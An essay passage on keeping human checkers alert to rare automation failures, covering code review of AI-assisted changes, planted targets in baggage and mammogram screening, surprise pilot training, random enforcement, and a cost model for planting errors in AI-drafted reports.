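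*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a larger difference in data from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. This could be a sign of complacency, but AI-assisted changes may also be more common in projects that have always reviewed less. By June 2026, review comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Trust in AI-written code can't easily explain the decline for changes with no trace of AI.

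The steady share of reversals is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of harm. It rules out a sudden collapse in quality more convincingly than a slow decline, because a defect can go unnoticed for months. The number of reversals also rose, which matters because customers are affected by how many defects there are rather than by their share of all changes. He and colleagues estimate that the typical developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before, while total changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

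Automated review may have made up for some of the missing human attention. Suppose 5% of changes are defective, a human reviewer misses 40% of defects and an AI reviewer misses 30%. Human review alone lets through 20 defects per 1,000 changes, AI review alone lets through 15, and both together let through 6 if they miss different things. The company may therefore have replaced human reviewers on many changes without losing much. But if the AI reviewer tends to overlook the mistakes the AI author makes, it will miss far more than 30% of them, and nobody would find out about those it misses in changes that no person reads.

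## Trials of deliberate unpredictability

An organization can find out how many defects its reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many they catch. Reviewers who know that defects are planted, but not when the next one will come, also have a reason to keep looking. Police use similar uncertainty when they breath-test drivers at random. Both methods leave machines as predictable as before. A more drastic idea is to make the machine itself behave unpredictably, so that people can't safely ignore it.

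### Why people miss rare targets

People who search for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare than when they are common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage check in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when half did. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of rounds of a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very bad at spotting items that hardly ever appeared.

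The failures of a reliable machine are rare targets too. People have trouble noticing rare targets even when they search without automation, so some of what looks like misplaced trust in a machine may just be this ordinary difficulty.

Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Researchers have forced people to wait before answering, shown them half of the image at a time, and used eye trackers to point out areas they had missed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven changes in an early series of experiments helped people find more rare targets. That change was to add ten bursts of 40 images, half of which showed a weapon, to a run of 1,000 X-ray images in which only 2% did. After each image in a burst, the researchers told people whether they had been right. People then missed rare weapons no more often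 than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a weapon without getting better at recognizing one. Two later studies, of cervical cancer screeners and newly trained baggage screeners, found that bursts improved recognition as well. Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off within a few dozen images.

Scattering the extra targets throughout the task seems to work equally well. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. One group searched 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T, mixed with 50 planted displays that all contained one. After each planted display, a red circle showed where the T was. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did when no displays were planted, and false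 alarms remained very rare.

In a smaller experiment with eye tracking, 32 people found 75.6% of the rare targets with planted displays and 68.0% without. With planted displays, they missed about a quarter fewer rare targets but had a third more displays to search. They also looked earlier at items that resembled the planted target, but they did not search more thoroughly, since they looked at about the same number of items before giving up.

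Planted tests may do little to help people catch failures that look different from the tests. When people had to find both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners don't know when a fake will appear. Once they report one, the system tells them it was a test. In the European Union, screeners who find too few fakes must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work.

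*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake threat images. Fifty-one screeners from that airport also rated 600 of these images. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the fakes projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% of those in bags.

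Screeners can spot some of these fakes because they look wrong, which is not the skill the airport wants to measure. If screeners caught every unrealistic fake, their 88% overall detection rate means they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. They may do much worse with real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners in undercover tests in the United States. Because of this gap, a good score on planted fakes can't replace a measurement of real performance. The gap does not prove that the fakes are useless, because undercover testers can hide a weapon better than software that inserts a stored image into the scan of a passing bag.

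Airports use projected images of fake weapons mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker and colleagues think the images may also directly help screeners find real weapons, but their evidence comes from students looking for letters. A proper test would compare how many hidden weapons screeners find with and without the images.

### Planted tumors and false alarms

Chen and Howe tried the same approach on simulated breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. The researchers asked whether one reader could do better if the time saved by dropping the second went into reading extra images that always contained a tumor. They raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. They told participants about the planted images, because no clinic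 could deceive its radiologists about them.

In the more realistic of two experiments, students looking for fuzzy white disks found more of the targets, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Among 10,000 healthy women, that rise in false alarms would mean roughly 1,300 more. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 13 or 14 students as initial readers, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but only a large one would justify so many false alarms.

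This result probably differs from Becker and colleagues' because the targets differed in how easy they were to recognize. Anyone who looks directly at a T can tell that it isn't an L, so encouraging people to look for Ts does little harm. But a shadow on a mammogram may remain ambiguous no matter how long a radiologist looks at it. Planted tests are therefore more promising for errors that a checker would recognize on sight, such as a wrong date, than for errors that require difficult judgment.

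### Surprise in pilot training

Airline pilots practice emergencies in simulators, often knowing which one is coming. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this prepares them. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 Boeing 747 pilots in the test responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it had in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They had trouble recognizing when to use the responses they knew.

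The test showed a weakness in predictable training, but not that surprises would fix it. A simulator experiment in the Netherlands compared predictable and unpredictable training. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 practice runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Half knew what would fail and practiced one failure repeatedly before moving on to the next. The others knew only that something would go wrong at the start of each pair of runs. For this second group, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the wind and timing. In a final test with an unexpected combination of failures, nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten.

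That is a very large difference, even for such a small experiment. But the groups did about equally well with a faulty speed indicator, which neither had practiced. The unpredictable training seems to have taught pilots more about the failures they practiced without making them better at handling surprises generally. That training was also more varied, and variety alone may explain part of the benefit. The researchers tested everyone soon after practice, so it is unclear how long the advantage lasts.

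American investigators had already recommended surprise training after a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009. When the plane stalled, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* links this mistake to routine stall training, which had taught pilots to maintain level flight. The investigators wanted airlines to surprise pilots with full stalls during training. A pilot who reacts badly in a simulator can try again.

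### Returning control to the operator

Supervisors also get practice if the automation occasionally hands the task back to them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight. During the first 40 minutes under automation, all groups detected few of its failures. One group then took over the engine gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

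Ten minutes of manual work in a 90-minute experiment was worthwhile because it improved monitoring over the remaining 40 minutes. But the benefit does not seem to depend on unpredictability, because the first group took over at a time fixed in advance. Manual control may have worked partly by making faults common for a while, as the bursts of X-ray images made weapons common. If so, a schedule that people know could work as well as a random one, and it would be safer for tasks in which a sudden handover is dangerous.

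Designers can also leave more of the job to people all the time. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of air traffic control in which, when the automation did less of the work, people were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. The drawback is that people also have to do more of the work when nothing is wrong.

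### Random enforcement

In Australia, police can stop any driver for a breath test, even without signs of drinking. Drivers can't predict where the next test will be, so they can only be sure of passing if they drive sober. Deaths from drunk driving fell sharply after New South Wales introduced random testing in 1982, although a large publicity campaign ran alongside it.

Many drivers slow down as they approach a fixed speed camera and speed up once they have passed it. Suppose a camera always stands on the same one of 20 roads and the fine is $200. Drivers who know where it is slow down there and never pay. If the police instead move an unmarked camera to a randomly chosen road every day, speeding on any of the 20 roads costs an average of $10 per trip.

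The weakness of an ordinary fixed camera is that it covers so little of the road, but it still makes sense where the danger is concentrated, such as outside a school. Predictable enforcement can also be hard to evade. Average-speed cameras time each car between two points, so drivers gain nothing by braking only at the cameras.

In a program called Random Road Watch, police in Queensland used a lottery to assign patrols to stretches of road and times of day. Evaluators credited the program with reducing crashes. But it also spread patrols over much more of the road network, which may have mattered more than their unpredictability.

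Randomness works best with carefully chosen probabilities. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols with software that applies game theory. Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals, and an attack does 3 units of harm at terminal A or 1 unit at terminal B if the patrol is at the other terminal. If the patrol is always at A, an attacker goes to B and does 1 unit of harm. If a coin toss decides where the patrol goes, the attacker chooses A and does 1.5 units on average, so this random schedule is worse than the predictable one. The best schedule puts the patrol at A three quarters of the time. An attack on either terminal then does 0.75 units of harm on average, even if the attacker knows the probabilities.

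Unpredictable patrols are a mixed strategy, like the one in Sequential Chicken, but they do not endanger ordinary travelers. Their effect on real attacks is almost impossible to measure because attacks are so rare.

### Machines that behave erratically

The best argument for making a machine itself less predictable comes from the 1993 flight simulation, in which people caught more failures when a program's reliability kept changing. However, that program failed at least 12 times an hour, and its failures hurt nobody. Deliberate failures in real systems would cause harm that the simulation left out.

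Unpredictability can lead people to reject good advice, which Gegoff and colleagues call disuse, as distinct from misuse, which is accepting bad advice. When a machine is wrong at random, people can't tell which advice to reject, so they may reject some of the good advice too. Unpredictability can also take people by surprise. The drivers who ran into Waymo's cars after unexpected stops may have been paying full attention.

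People may also do worse with an erratic aid than with none. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes into circles and ellipses. An aid that was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, made them slower than they were without help. One that was right 82% of the time did not make them significantly faster. When the researchers mixed aids of differing reliability at random, performance depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether the particular suggestion was correct. The students probably found it harder to learn which aid to trust.

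Zhang and colleagues cite an influential estimate by Wickens and Dixon that automation can be worse than none if its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. A simple calculation suggests why no single threshold fits every task. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and an aid with probability *a*, independently of each other, in a choice between two answers. If the person follows the aid in half of their disagreements, the combined accuracy is

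*ha* + ½[*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)] = (*h* + *a*)/2.

An aid that is right 70% of the time therefore lowers a person's accuracy from 80% to 75%, but raises another's from 60% to 65%. In this model, an aid helps only if it is more accurate than the person using it. Someone who knew the aid was less accurate could ignore its advice and lose only the time spent reading it.

The experiments described earlier also conflict with a fixed threshold. Recruiters became slightly more accurate with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, and fact-checkers gained more than 3 percentage points from one that was right 73% of the time. In a simulated task, even alarms that caught only 68.75% of problems were better than none. The estimate is a useful warning that a mediocre aid can do harm, but designers can't use it to determine how unreliable a machine may safely be.

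Another problem with making cars erratic is that a car that sometimes fails to yield keeps pedestrians careful only by endangering them. Even shared space, which creates uncertainty across a whole street, depends on drivers making their intentions clear.

### Remedies that keep the machine predictable

Showing how confident a system is can direct people's attention without making its behavior erratic. When the fact-checkers saw an AI's probabilities, the effort they saved was mostly on statements about which the AI was confident. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and it can't reveal errors that the AI makes with great confidence. But low probabilities show people which cases to read closely, unlike the detailed explanations that Gegoff and colleagues tested.

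A system can also ask for the person's judgment before revealing its own. The person then can't copy the machine, and each disagreement marks a case that needs another look. Victoria's breast screening program applies this principle to pairs of radiologists. A second judgment helps most if it catches what the first missed, but Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one searcher misses a target, a second tends to miss it too. Judging first also takes as long as working without AI, so it suits a quick diagnosis better than a 30-page report.

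Monitoring attention is most useful when the system can respond safely to inattention. *Adaptive automation* returns some or all control to an inattentive person to get them involved again. In a car, that means handing over the wheel when the driver is least prepared to take it. A gentler change would be to vary the timing of attention reminders, so that drivers could no longer learn when to nudge the wheel. The car itself would still behave predictably, but drivers might respond to the reminders without watching the road.

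Employers could also pay people for the rare errors they find. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. How often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than its reward, so a bonus may not fully make up for rarity.

### When unpredictability helps

Deliberate unpredictability is most defensible when the random event does no harm in itself. A fake gun in an X-ray image can't hurt anyone, and a simulated stall can't bring down a plane. But an AI that deliberately misdiagnoses a real patient to keep a physician alert puts the patient at risk without giving them a say in the test.

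People should know that tests occur but not when. Random breath tests can't deter drivers who have never heard of them, and drivers who know where the tests are can take another road. Keeping the whole program secret would also damage trust once people found out. The tests need to resemble the failures that matter, since Becker and colleagues found no benefit for targets that never appeared in the planted displays.

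Feedback on planted targets should be prompt, although it may not be what makes people more alert. Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggested that planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Feedback is still necessary outside the laboratory because, without it, a screener who spots a fake bomb may evacuate the terminal, and one who misses it learns nothing from the mistake.

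### An AI that drafts reports

No published trial seems to have planted errors in an AI's everyday output to keep the people who check it alert. In the trial with physicians in Pakistan, researchers inserted errors to measure how the physicians handled them. Companies that pay people to label data often mix in questions with known answers, but mainly to identify careless workers.

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 reports a month and makes a serious error in 10 of them. A checker spends three minutes on each draft, or 50 hours in total, and catches half of the errors. The organization then plants errors in 40 of the correct drafts, which raises the share of drafts with an error from 1% to 5%. Software keeps the original versions and restores them after the check. The checker becomes more alert and catches 65% of the real errors, so 3.5 slip through instead of 5.

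Each planted error also takes 10 minutes to create, and handling the checker's response takes another 5, for a total of 600 minutes. The checker spends 20 seconds longer on every draft, which adds 333 minutes. If the checker also raises ten more false alarms that take 15 minutes each to resolve, the program takes about 18 hours a month, or 12 hours for each additional real error caught. The program would take more time than it saved if a missed error took 200 minutes to repair, but would save far more than it took if the repair took 5,000.

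The benefit also depends on which kinds of errors the organization plants. If all the planted errors are wrong figures, but half of the real ones are missing facts, the checker may improve only at finding wrong figures. The program would then catch 0.75 more errors a month and take about 24 hours for each one.

The checker will miss about 14 of the 40 planted errors, and the software must remove all of those. If it left one in ten in place, 1.4 planted errors would reach readers, almost as many as the 1.5 real errors the program prevents. For medical reports, the organization could avoid this danger by planting errors only in copies that nobody will use, but the checker would then have more drafts to read.

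If the organization instead chose an AI that really made 40 more errors, the checker would miss 17.5 of the 50 errors even after catching 65% of them. The checker would have to catch 90% to miss only five, as before.

Marking uncertain drafts could be better than either. Suppose the AI marks 200 drafts as uncertain, and these contain eight of the ten errors. The checker spends nine minutes on each marked draft and 90 seconds on each of the others, for the same total of 50 hours. If the checker catches 80% of the errors in marked drafts and 25% in the rest, they miss 3.1 errors on average.

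| Arrangement | Real errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checking | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 planted errors, all removed later | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| AI that makes 40 more errors | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| AI that marks uncertain drafts | 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

The last result depends on the AI marking the drafts that are likely to contain errors. If the marked drafts contained less than about 45% of the errors, the checker would catch fewer errors than with ordinary checking, because most of them would be in drafts checked for only 90 seconds.

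Planted errors can help the organization discover this problem, because without them it sees the errors that the checker catches but doesn't know how many remain. Planting forty errors a month would measure the catch rate to within about 15 percentage points after one month and about 4 after a year. Putting some in the unmarked drafts would show how often the checker misses errors there, where a confident AI is most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing.
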